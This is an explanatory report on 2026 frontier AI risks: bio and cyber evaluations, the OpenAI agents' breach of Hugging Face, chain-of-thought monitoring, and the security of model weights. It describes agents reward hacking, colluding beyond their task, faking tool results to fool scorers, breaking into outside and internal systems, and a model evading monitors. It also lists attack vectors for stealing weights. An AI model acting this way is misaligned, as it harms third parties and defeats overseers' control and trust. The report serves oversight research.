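Anthropic judged in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had likely passed the first threshold, CB-1, according to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's framework. In the *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with Claude Mythos 5 in June, the company again assumed CB-1 capabilities but concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. It said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models, and that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced threat actors.

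Anthropic could say both things because CB-2 requires more than significant help. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the threshold previously covered assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the revised wording, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new test appears harder to meet.

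The company has reached the same conclusion about later models. In July it treated Claude Opus 5 as CB-1 but not CB-2, and it gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same chemical and biological protections. It also found that the more capable Mythos 5.2, released in November, had not crossed CB-2.

The evidence for the November finding comes partly from expert teams who worked on difficult research problems with the model's help. Mowshowitz quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task in the 16 hours allowed without the model, and in another, 14 of 16 said the same. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without AI would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model overestimated the novelty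 of small changes to existing work.

These results, like those of an earlier trial, suggest that experts already save a great deal of time by using models. In a planning exercise reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 with models and 0.37 with only the internet, though even the best plans were not fully viable. These studies measure plans and reports, so they do not show whether an expert with a model would succeed more often in the laboratory. Participants believed they could not have managed alone, but that is weaker evidence than a comparison with a control group.

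Mowshowitz agrees with the decision on CB-2 but complains that Anthropic has not explained what score would have changed it. He doubts that this method will identify the dangerous model in advance if each model does only slightly better than the last. MCNAIR independently reviewed the same finding for Mythos 5.1 and points out that it depends on labor-intensive tests with people.

A threshold finding protects people only if the safeguards it requires are running. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic's biological classifiers had been inactive for 11 months in its exchanges with contractors. The lapse gave contractors access to capable models without a filter that the company considered necessary, though it does not show that any of them wanted a weapon.

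Some evidence also comes from real use. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of its models "could support biological weapons development". This is Anthropic's own account, and "could support" is cautious wording, since legitimate and hostile research can look alike. If Anthropic's suspicion was correct, the risk came from trained scientists, the group for whom there is the least laboratory evidence.

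### Cyberattacks in a simulated network

In cybersecurity, testers can let a model attempt the whole attack. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this on a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practice. On its range "The Last Ones", a model must complete 32 steps to take over a corporate network. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, as The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports. The model also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles, which test individual hacking skills.

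AISI later tested a version of the same model saved after more training. It completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first range in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts are too few to rank these systems. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 7% to 65% for a system that succeeded 3 times in 10, and 26% to 88% for one that succeeded 6 times. The improvement on the first cyber range could therefore be luck. Success on the second cyber range is better evidence of progress, since every model had previously failed there.

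AISI's networks had no active defenders or security monitoring, so a model could act conspicuously without being detected. A real company might detect the intrusion early and shut the attacker out. According to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, Mythos Preview could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks. AISI's test of autonomous attacks did not allow human help, but a real attacker could take over whenever the model got stuck.

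To cause mass casualties, an attacker who had taken over an office network would still have to reach equipment whose failure could hurt people, and then cause damage that operators could not quickly repair. An attack might meet California's definition of catastrophic risk without injuring anyone, if it cost a company more than a billion dollars.

### OpenAI's "Critical" designation

OpenAI has made a stronger claim than AISI's ranges could support. On August 7, 2026, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On September 1, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model to meet its Critical threshold. A model meets this threshold if, when suitably equipped, it can discover new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work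 out how to attack them without human direction. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections.

In less than a month, OpenAI went from saying it could not rule out a capability to saying the model had it, a claim that requires positive evidence rather than just doubt. OpenAI ran the evaluations and set the threshold itself, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust. But the designation also had drawbacks for the company. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted access to those tools and warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

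Skeptics suspect that such announcements also serve as advertising. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes the case against Anthropic, which presented Mythos Preview as so dangerous that it started an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Critics pointed out that GPT-5.5 did equally well on a range of cyber benchmarks. This is a good argument that Mythos was not unique, but both models could be dangerous, and AISI's results for Mythos did not come from Anthropic.

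Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) quotes Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, as saying that Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as many flaws as its predecessor in comparable scans of real software. It also reports Anthropic's own benchmark, in which the model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities. Grinstead's report is more persuasive, because the model may have read about the published flaws in training, which would make them easier to find. His report also shows how defenders can benefit, since they can repair the flaws the model finds if they get to use it before an attacker does.

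### Where official assessments agree

Government and international assessors agree more about what models know than about what people can do with them. Hindustan Times reports that AISI concluded in December 2025 that major models could reliably write scientific protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also says that leading models perform well on virology and laboratory troubleshooting compared with experts. Citing the same report, Hong and colleagues write that there has been little research on whether this helps people in physical laboratories.

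The American standards center contributed evidence on chemistry through DualChem, the test on which the best model scored about 67%. That score also measures knowledge. The American government's wider view is harder to compare with AISI's, because the June 2026 order calls for classified cyber tests and the center had reportedly stopped publishing its research by November.

We can be fairly confident that frontier models have expert-level knowledge relevant to biological weapons and can attack weakly defended networks on their own. It remains uncertain how much the models raise the chance that a novice could make a weapon, and there is hardly any laboratory evidence on how much they help experts. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* states that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological-weapons project or making a pathogen by itself.

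### Why a failed test proves little

A single success shows that a model can complete an attack under the conditions of the test. A failure may be due to bad luck, poor prompting or too little time. A model that fails ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate of about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even a 5% rate would give an attacker a 40% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. That chance would be lower if a failed attempt alerted real defenders, but someone experimenting on a private copy of the target could keep trying.

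Testers can make a model's failure less ambiguous by giving it more time, better tools and more computation, but they can never try every method that a future user might invent. A negative result can also become outdated quickly. No model had solved AISI's second range until a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview did, without a new product release. In the Zhang study, a tester who measured only the assisted novices would have underestimated the models.

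Gladstone warned in 2024 that tests could also be gamed. A developer can train a model to refuse the specific questions in a test without removing the knowledge needed to answer them. More troublingly, even an honest developer's model may recognize a test and behave differently during it.

There is now good evidence that AI models can recognize when they are being tested. According to *Overview*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about Mythos Preview, the model privately considered whether it was in a test in about 29% of the transcripts from one audit of its behavior. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that such awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges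 that this makes their behavior in real settings harder to predict.

To hide knowledge of biology, a model that recognizes a test would still have to give wrong answers on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The figures on recognition do not show that Claude did this. They cast more doubt on tests of conduct, such as whether a model stays within its permissions, because a model may behave well when it suspects it is being watched. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic therefore also relied on monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use, outside testing and interpretability research, which examines the computations inside the model.

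## How control of an AI system could be lost, and what the 2026 incidents show

People who fear losing control of AI describe a chain of events that could end in disaster. Developers reward a model for the wrong behavior during training, usually without noticing. The model becomes capable enough for that behavior to do real damage. Monitoring misses the behavior, or the people on duty misread what they see. By the time the developers try to correct the model, it has gained access or made copies of itself that they cannot remove.

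In 2024 Gladstone had to rely mostly on theory for this argument. In July 2026 agents run by OpenAI broke into another AI company, and the investigations that followed produced detailed evidence of how training, capability and monitoring can go wrong together.

### Rewarding the wrong behavior

In reinforcement learning, a common late stage of training, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and a program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behavior more frequent. The grader is often another program that checks only what its designers thought to check, so a model that finds a shortcut to a high score learns to take shortcuts. Researchers call this reward hacking.

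In its technical report on the July breach, OpenAI gives the example of an agent that was asked during training to recreate a piece of software it could test but not see. The agent got into the place where the original was stored, copied it into its answer and received a reward. OpenAI searched its old training records and found that this kind of probing had become more common over the course of one of the runs that produced the model behind the breach. The agents had also begun to share data through unapproved channels.

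METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes models that cheated on its evaluations even though they knew users would not want them to. Clearer instructions can help when a model misunderstands a task, but a model that understands its instructions and ignores them needs different training.

There is good evidence that training can reward the wrong behavior. How much this contributed to the breach is less certain, because OpenAI examined its own records and already knew what it was looking for. OpenAI says only that the rewards "may have contributed".

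### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw. Most of the agents that caused the incident ran on an unusually persistent research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had turned off its product safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It relied on isolation instead, intending each agent to work alone and without open internet access.

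The agents' isolation failed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. They used exposed login credentials and previously unknown software flaws to run code on 41 of the company's servers and download four private code repositories. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said in Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* that a talented human hacker would typically need a couple of weeks for such an attack.

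Hugging Face, not OpenAI, discovered the intrusion. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced it on July 16 and informed law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, eight days after Hugging Face was first compromised, a security alert led OpenAI to agents that were by then breaking into its own research systems. OpenAI connected the agents to the Hugging Face breach on July 20, when the two companies compared stolen credentials, and told the public on July 21.

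OpenAI had several earlier chances to recognize the danger:

| Date in 2026 | Warning sign | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| May 13 | Agents used other people's accounts to probe Hugging Face | Missed the probing at the time |
| Late May | An internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet | Leaders handling the July 5 incident did not grasp its significance |
| June 27 | A security tool detected agents scanning the research network | On-call staff traced this to ExploitGym but advised that the test need not stop |
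| July 5 | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | Engineers repaired and rebuilt the service, and cyber tests resumed on July 7 |

Months later, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, uncovered the full extent of the May 13 activity. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that OpenAI had disclosed part of this activity in August, and that researchers found no evidence of a breach in May. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI admitted some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

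The June and July entries are more troubling than the missed probing because people did receive those alerts. On June 27 staff correctly identified the test that was causing the activity and let it continue. On July 5 the responders closed the hole that the agents had used, which is a sensible response to a human intruder, who may give up or go elsewhere. But they did not deal with the agents' behavior. OpenAI then restarted the same kind of test with agents that had learned to look for holes, and the agents were back on the internet by July 8.

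No one was systematically reading what the agents wrote about their plans, either. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI admitted it had never monitored the model that escaped. Its program for reading models' reasoning had focused on agents that write code for OpenAI's staff.

### What the two investigations concluded

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the breach a "warning shot" and says its contributing causes included reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorized communication, and agents' tendency to adopt one another's goals. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these may have no solution. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that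 had learned not to give up were more likely to go out of bounds the longer they worked.

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR partly disagrees. It found that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They already had a way to produce the answers, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the agents' attack on a real company did not improve their scores.

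METR also found that agents recognized the attack as outside their assigned task and joined anyway, partly because they were inclined to help the other agents. Over 90% of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. METR thinks the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have. The cyber tests described earlier mostly measure agents working alone, so they could underestimate what many agents can do together.

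METR took no payment, but OpenAI chose the dates and agreed to a list of seven questions, all about the agents. The review did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or how well its staff responded. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though METR says it knows of no important removal that the report does not mention. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts. These were too many to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR calls its AI assistants "often-unreliable".

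The main account of OpenAI's institutional failure comes from OpenAI itself. To its credit, the company published some embarrassing details, but no independent investigator has publicly explained why staff let the test continue in June, or why news of what a team saw in May did not reach the right people.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the initial activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, and later put the figure at over 30 hours. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly. But an incident is easier to detect when the monitor's designers already know its details, and OpenAI says it used hindsight to improve its searches of old records. An alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and the people who received one on June 27 let the test continue. OpenAI has now told staff to pause an activity if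 they cannot rule out danger within 30 minutes of a severe alert, which addresses this problem more directly than a better monitor would.

### Why developers read a model's reasoning

Investigators could study the agents' motives because reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper from July 2025, explains that developers reward the final answer and usually do not grade the reasoning directly, so training puts less pressure on a model to hide bad intentions in its reasoning than in its answer. An automated monitor can read the chain of thought and flag a plan to cheat before the model carries it out.

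The breach shows how useful it can be to read an agent's reasoning. METR found false tool results in at least 96 transcripts, where agents had made it look as though they had run a different command. The examples it saw were small tests, meant to fool the scorer. However, the agents made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning and often described the deception in plain words. OpenAI says that the manipulation it observed never affected the logs its graders and monitors see, while METR says that transcripts it received from OpenAI had been altered by the agents. The two may be referring to different logs. Either way, the reasoning was a more truthful record than the agents' own account of their actions. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the investigators, told Gizmodo that a lack of reasoning transcripts "would have greatly undermined our investigation".

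A model's written reasoning is already becoming less reliable as evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to underperform deliberately, it could do so undetected by monitors. It could also sometimes evade them while carrying out sabotage at the testers' request. OpenAI's technical report on the model, quoted by The Stack, calls the change a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

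OpenAI adds that these results come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hides coded messages in innocent-looking text, and says Astra is better behaved overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol.

That comparison is hard to interpret if the flags depend partly on what the model writes in its reasoning. Fewer flags could mean that Astra misbehaves less or that its reasoning reveals less. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary on the technical report, argues that the decline invalidates some of OpenAI's key results, though not its findings about behavior. It also predicts that reasoning will become even harder to monitor and says that no replacement for this monitoring looks promising. A good replacement would have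 to find misbehavior without relying on what the model writes.

Some of the concern is about Astra's design. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI used looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of their work without producing text. Several experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique. OpenAI told Axios that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was unintentional (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026).

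Even perfectly readable reasoning would not guarantee a timely response. Küsters notes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that detecting a problem in one transcript is very different from raising useful alerts across millions. A monitor that wrongly flags one transcript in a thousand would produce 1,000 false alarms per million, and tired staff might dismiss a real alert among them.

### Other incidents in 2026

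Anthropic had a similar problem. On July 30 it disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organizations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests going back to April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The misconfiguration makes these breaches weaker evidence that the models can escape good containment. But laboratories will keep making mistakes, and in this case the mistakes harmed other organizations.

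In an earlier case, Business Standard reports, a researcher asked an early version of Mythos to escape an isolated system and send a message back. The model did so, then took further actions that Anthropic found concerning. The escape shows that the model could carry out a dangerous instruction, but only the further actions are evidence that it might do more than it was asked.

Britain's AI Security Institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8% of runs. This is more informative than an account of a single incident because it includes the runs in which nothing went wrong. However, the rate would depend heavily on the tasks and permissions the testers gave the model, so it is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

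The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Outside researchers have also linked OpenAI's agents to activity on a dormant German wiki and in RubyGems, a public library of software. OpenAI acknowledged some of these incidents only after others had reported them. We therefore can't tell from the number of disclosures which company's models are safest, because a company that looks harder for accidents and publishes more about them will appear to have more.

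### From a hacked company to a catastrophe

The Hugging Face breach resembles the feared loss of control in important ways. No person told the agents to attack the company, and some of the agents wrote that they might be exceeding their authority. For more than a week, their developer did not know what they were doing, and its first repair failed.

However, the agents did not gain lasting control. Many of their runs ended at the same time early on July 12, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on July 13. After the alert on July 19, OpenAI shut the test down and later locked away the weights. It had reported that all workloads using that family of models were shut down by July 23, but it found and stopped one more version on July 29. OpenAI would have more trouble finding a copy on someone else's computers.

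The later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems may be more worrying than the attack on Hugging Face. On July 19, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool OpenAI uses to monitor its security. An agent with that access might be able to interfere with the people trying to stop it. OpenAI began stopping the tests the same day and regained control.

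There was no mass harm either. The agents stole code and credentials, but nobody has reported an injury. They were trying to pass a test, so they had little reason to continue after it ended. OpenAI had also removed its normal safeguards and given them a hacking exercise that included tasks with no known solution. In preliminary experiments afterwards, OpenAI found that the instructions and software used in its products could reduce the models' tendency to attack other systems more than a hundredfold. This suggests ordinary customers face much less risk. It is less reassuring about the laboratories, because they have to test each more capable model with its safeguards off to find out what it can do.

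A catastrophe would require agents to pursue a harmful goal beyond a single task, keep running after the developer tried to stop them, and gain some means of hurting people on a large scale. Deliberately deceiving humans would also help them, but Greenblatt (2026) writes in his own summary of the investigation that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to do so. The incident is strong evidence that agents will break rules to complete a task and that a leading laboratory can fail to notice. We cannot infer from it how likely agents are to acquire lasting goals that conflict with ours.

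Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, argues that cyber benchmarks and expert assessments had already suggested that models could carry out a breach like this one. The greater surprise is that they did it without being asked. Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, writes in Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal view, the breach was a major warning shot and might be the last. She might be right if more capable agents learn to hide their plans. But agents could become more capable without getting better at hiding, and the next failure might again be easy to see afterwards.

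Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has long worried about this kind of behavior. Like Gladstone, he expects an agent to seek control as a means to almost any goal, and he adds that there are few cases in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) argues that current training methods can give agents goals that nobody chose, including self-preservation, and proposes building systems that explain the world but do not act in it.

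LeCun rejects the idea that intelligence brings a wish for power. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that humans seek dominance because of their evolutionary history, which machines do not share. LeCun also doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence, because they learn mainly from text and understand the physical world poorly. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is also skeptical of language models' reasoning, but he argues in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023) that unreliable systems can do serious harm if people give them enough access.

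The breach supports Hinton's point that AI systems can seek power without an evolved desire for dominance. The agents sought credentials and administrator access because these were useful for passing a test. The breach also supports Marcus, since the agents misunderstood the scorer, got in one another's way and attacked a company for nothing. If LeCun is right to doubt that language models can plan well over long periods in the physical world, a developer may always be able to regain control after an accident like this one. Hinton and Bengio expect future systems to overcome those weaknesses, in which case a developer that took eight days to notice a breach might be too late to regain control.

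## Theft and infiltration at the laboratories

A developer has even less chance of regaining control over a model once a thief has copied its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Sella Nevo and colleagues, RAND, 2024) reports at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. It cites press reports about models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

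### What a thief can take

A model's weights are the most valuable single target because they combine the results of all the data, research and computing power that went into training. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights would need only enough computing power to run the model and its architecture, which the thief might be able to infer from the weights. RAND estimated the running cost at less than half a cent for about 750 words.

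The weights are large, probably several terabytes for a model like GPT-4, which helps the defender. At one gigabyte per second, a thief could copy a two-terabyte model out of the building in 33 minutes. If the hardware limited outgoing data to one megabyte per second, the theft would take 23 days, giving a security team much longer to notice.

Training methods are harder to protect than model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a follow-up to the report on weights, points out that this knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. A short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it. A thief would still have to pay for a training run, but a better method could make that run much cheaper and so shorten the breakout timeline. The method would also remain useful for later models, whereas stolen weights go out of date.

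A company's plans are also worth stealing, including its release dates, business deals and meetings with governments. They could help a competitor or a foreign ministry, though their theft is unlikely to cause mass harm by itself.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

For the 2024 report, Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. They identified 38 ways to steal model weights and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them against real systems of some kind.

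| Type of attack | Number of vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Exploiting a software flaw unknown to its maker |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Using a deliberate backdoor in login software |
| Bypassing the main defenses | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Training an imitation on the model's answers |
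| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Reading a machine's electromagnetic emissions |
| Physical access | 7 | Planting a portable device |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tampering with equipment before delivery |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee or getting a spy hired |

A company that defends well against one kind of attack may still be vulnerable to another. For example, a company with excellent software security can still lose its model weights to an employee who takes a bribe.

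RAND divided attackers into five classes by their resources and defined a security level for each. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
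| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Fewer people with access, software that prevents copying, an insider-threat program |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, integrity tests for employees |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

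RAND asked experts to score how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. It then placed defenses against that attack in the lowest security level whose class of attacker had a score above 1. Eight attacks scored only 1 for the three weaker classes but were likely feasible for states, so a company could reasonably ignore them until it had to worry about intelligence agencies. To allow for some defenses failing, the higher levels also require independent layers of security, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

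RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 could not be achieved at the time and would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the highest levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND therefore offers its lists as benchmarks to adapt, and a company that implemented every measure listed for a level might still not be secure against the attackers named for that level.

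### What is known about the laboratories' defenses

No frontier laboratory appears to have published which of RAND's levels it meets, and no outside auditor has published an assessment. RAND wrote in 2026 that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels, which is an expectation rather than a finding. Certification under existing US government standards would not settle the question either. IFP (2025), a comment submitted to the government by the think tank Institute for Progress, argued that these standards were incomplete against the most sophisticated attackers and proposed that the government help companies with security design, staff screening and testing.

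The most detailed account of one laboratory's weaknesses comes from a November 2026 Reuters report, carried by The Indian Express, that cites anonymous sources. Five people familiar with the matter said that some OpenAI employees had complained about security since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022 and had taken their concerns to senior leaders and the board. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

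The five sources said OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. They also said the company had kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, where a determined intruder might find it. Three people said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes used to test new models, even though employees often modified them. This is troubling given the Hugging Face breach, in which agents escaped a test environment.

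OpenAI replied that it is one of the most targeted organizations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. It said the main repository does not contain the model weights or all of the company's code, and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It also said it now reviews its internal tools regularly. Two of the sources agreed that the company's approach was changing, and one said that a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, had reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August.

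Having five sources makes the account more credible than having one, but readers cannot tell what access each source had or how recently. The sources' account and OpenAI's reply could also both be true. A company can guard its weights well and still expose its training methods to thousands of people, and it can have started regular reviews after years without them.

Two known intrusions support the concern about training methods more than the concern about weights. Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took details of its technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, according to a New York Times account relayed by fzone.cz's *Hack vývojářů z OpenAI vyvolává mnohé obavy*. Executives told employees and the board but not the public, because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. They did not inform the FBI either,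 because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government and so saw no threat to national security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, later shared a memo with some board members about the danger of Chinese infiltration.

In July 2026 three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. Through those accounts they reached some internal systems, including the main code repository. The researchers shared their findings with OpenAI, which says it took steps to minimize the risk of similar attacks. If three people could reach the repository this way, its defenses were probably well short of what RAND would want against a criminal syndicate. The intrusion does not show how well OpenAI protected its model weights.

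Anthropic has had an intrusion as well. In October another security startup, Cathedral Systems, said it had gained access to Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included business contacts and basic user account records, a much less alarming description than Cathedral's. No public evidence shows which description is more accurate.

### Data centers and their suppliers

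Laboratories have to secure the data centers where their models run as well as their offices. Gladstone's second report, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), examines data centers, hardware and software supply chains, energy, and personnel security at AI developers. It argues that a cheap attack could disable a leading data center for months, and that spies could steal or watch the models inside.

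Much of the supply-chain concern is about China. Some data-center components "are mostly or exclusively built in China", according to Raw Story's *'Brutal gut-punch'*, which relays a TIME article about the report. A supplier could tamper with a part before delivery, though the country where it was made does not show that anyone did. A country that makes nearly all of a component could also delay replacements after an attack.

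Edouard Harris also told TIME that dozens of these sites could become "stranded assets" because nobody could retrofit them to the required standard. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, the Harris brothers believe the problem probably extends to OpenAI's Stargate project, which was then under construction. RAND's work makes the concern about retrofitting plausible, since SL4 may require changes to how companies set up data centers and some SL5 measures could take years to implement.

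But the claim about every leading data center is hard to check. The public version of the report is redacted, and Gladstone randomized the length of the missing passages so readers could not guess their contents. The authors spent a year on their research and visited a data center, which would have helped them find weaknesses, but visiting one site cannot show that all the others share them. The report is best read as a list of dangers for each operator to investigate.

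### Linwei Ding and the Google files

The best-documented theft by a laboratory employee involved documents rather than model weights. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* states that he stole thousands of pages about Google's AI technology for the benefit of China. At the time of the verdict he faced up to 15 years in prison for each espionage count and 10 for each theft count, according to Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026).

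Ding had worked on software for the supercomputing data centers where Google trains its models. According to court records cited in Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*, he took more than 2,000 pages between May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to his personal cloud account.

When prosecutors first charged him in 2024, they alleged that he had pasted material into a notes application, converted it to PDFs and uploaded the PDFs so that Google would not detect the copying, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. They also said that he was secretly working for two Chinese startups, one of which he had founded, and that a colleague scanned his badge to make it look as if he was in the office. Google confronted him about some uploads in December 2023, about 19 months after the copying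 began. He said they were a record of his work and that he did not intend to leave Google.

Google had authorized Ding to access much of this material, so an ordinary login check would not have stopped him. Monitoring for unusual patterns, such as one person copying hundreds of confidential files, might have helped. Asking employees to declare outside business interests could also have helped, although a determined thief would lie.

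### The recording device at OpenAI

The second case has not gone to trial. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI identified a suspect, Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined the company in 2025, and reported him to the FBI. Agents arrested him on October 9 on a charge of using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications. He has pleaded not guilty.

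The Tribune's *FBI arrests Saudi National for allegedly installing hidden audio recorder* describes the evidence in the complaint. Alfozan was not authorized to enter the room, but cameras recorded him near it several times. He had asked an internal tool about meeting rooms, executives' locations and meetings with outside partners. A chatbot account linked to his wife contained questions about building and hiding a recorder. On October 5, a camera that OpenAI had installed in the room recorded him entering and apparently looking behind the television. Security staff found a similar recorder in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building.

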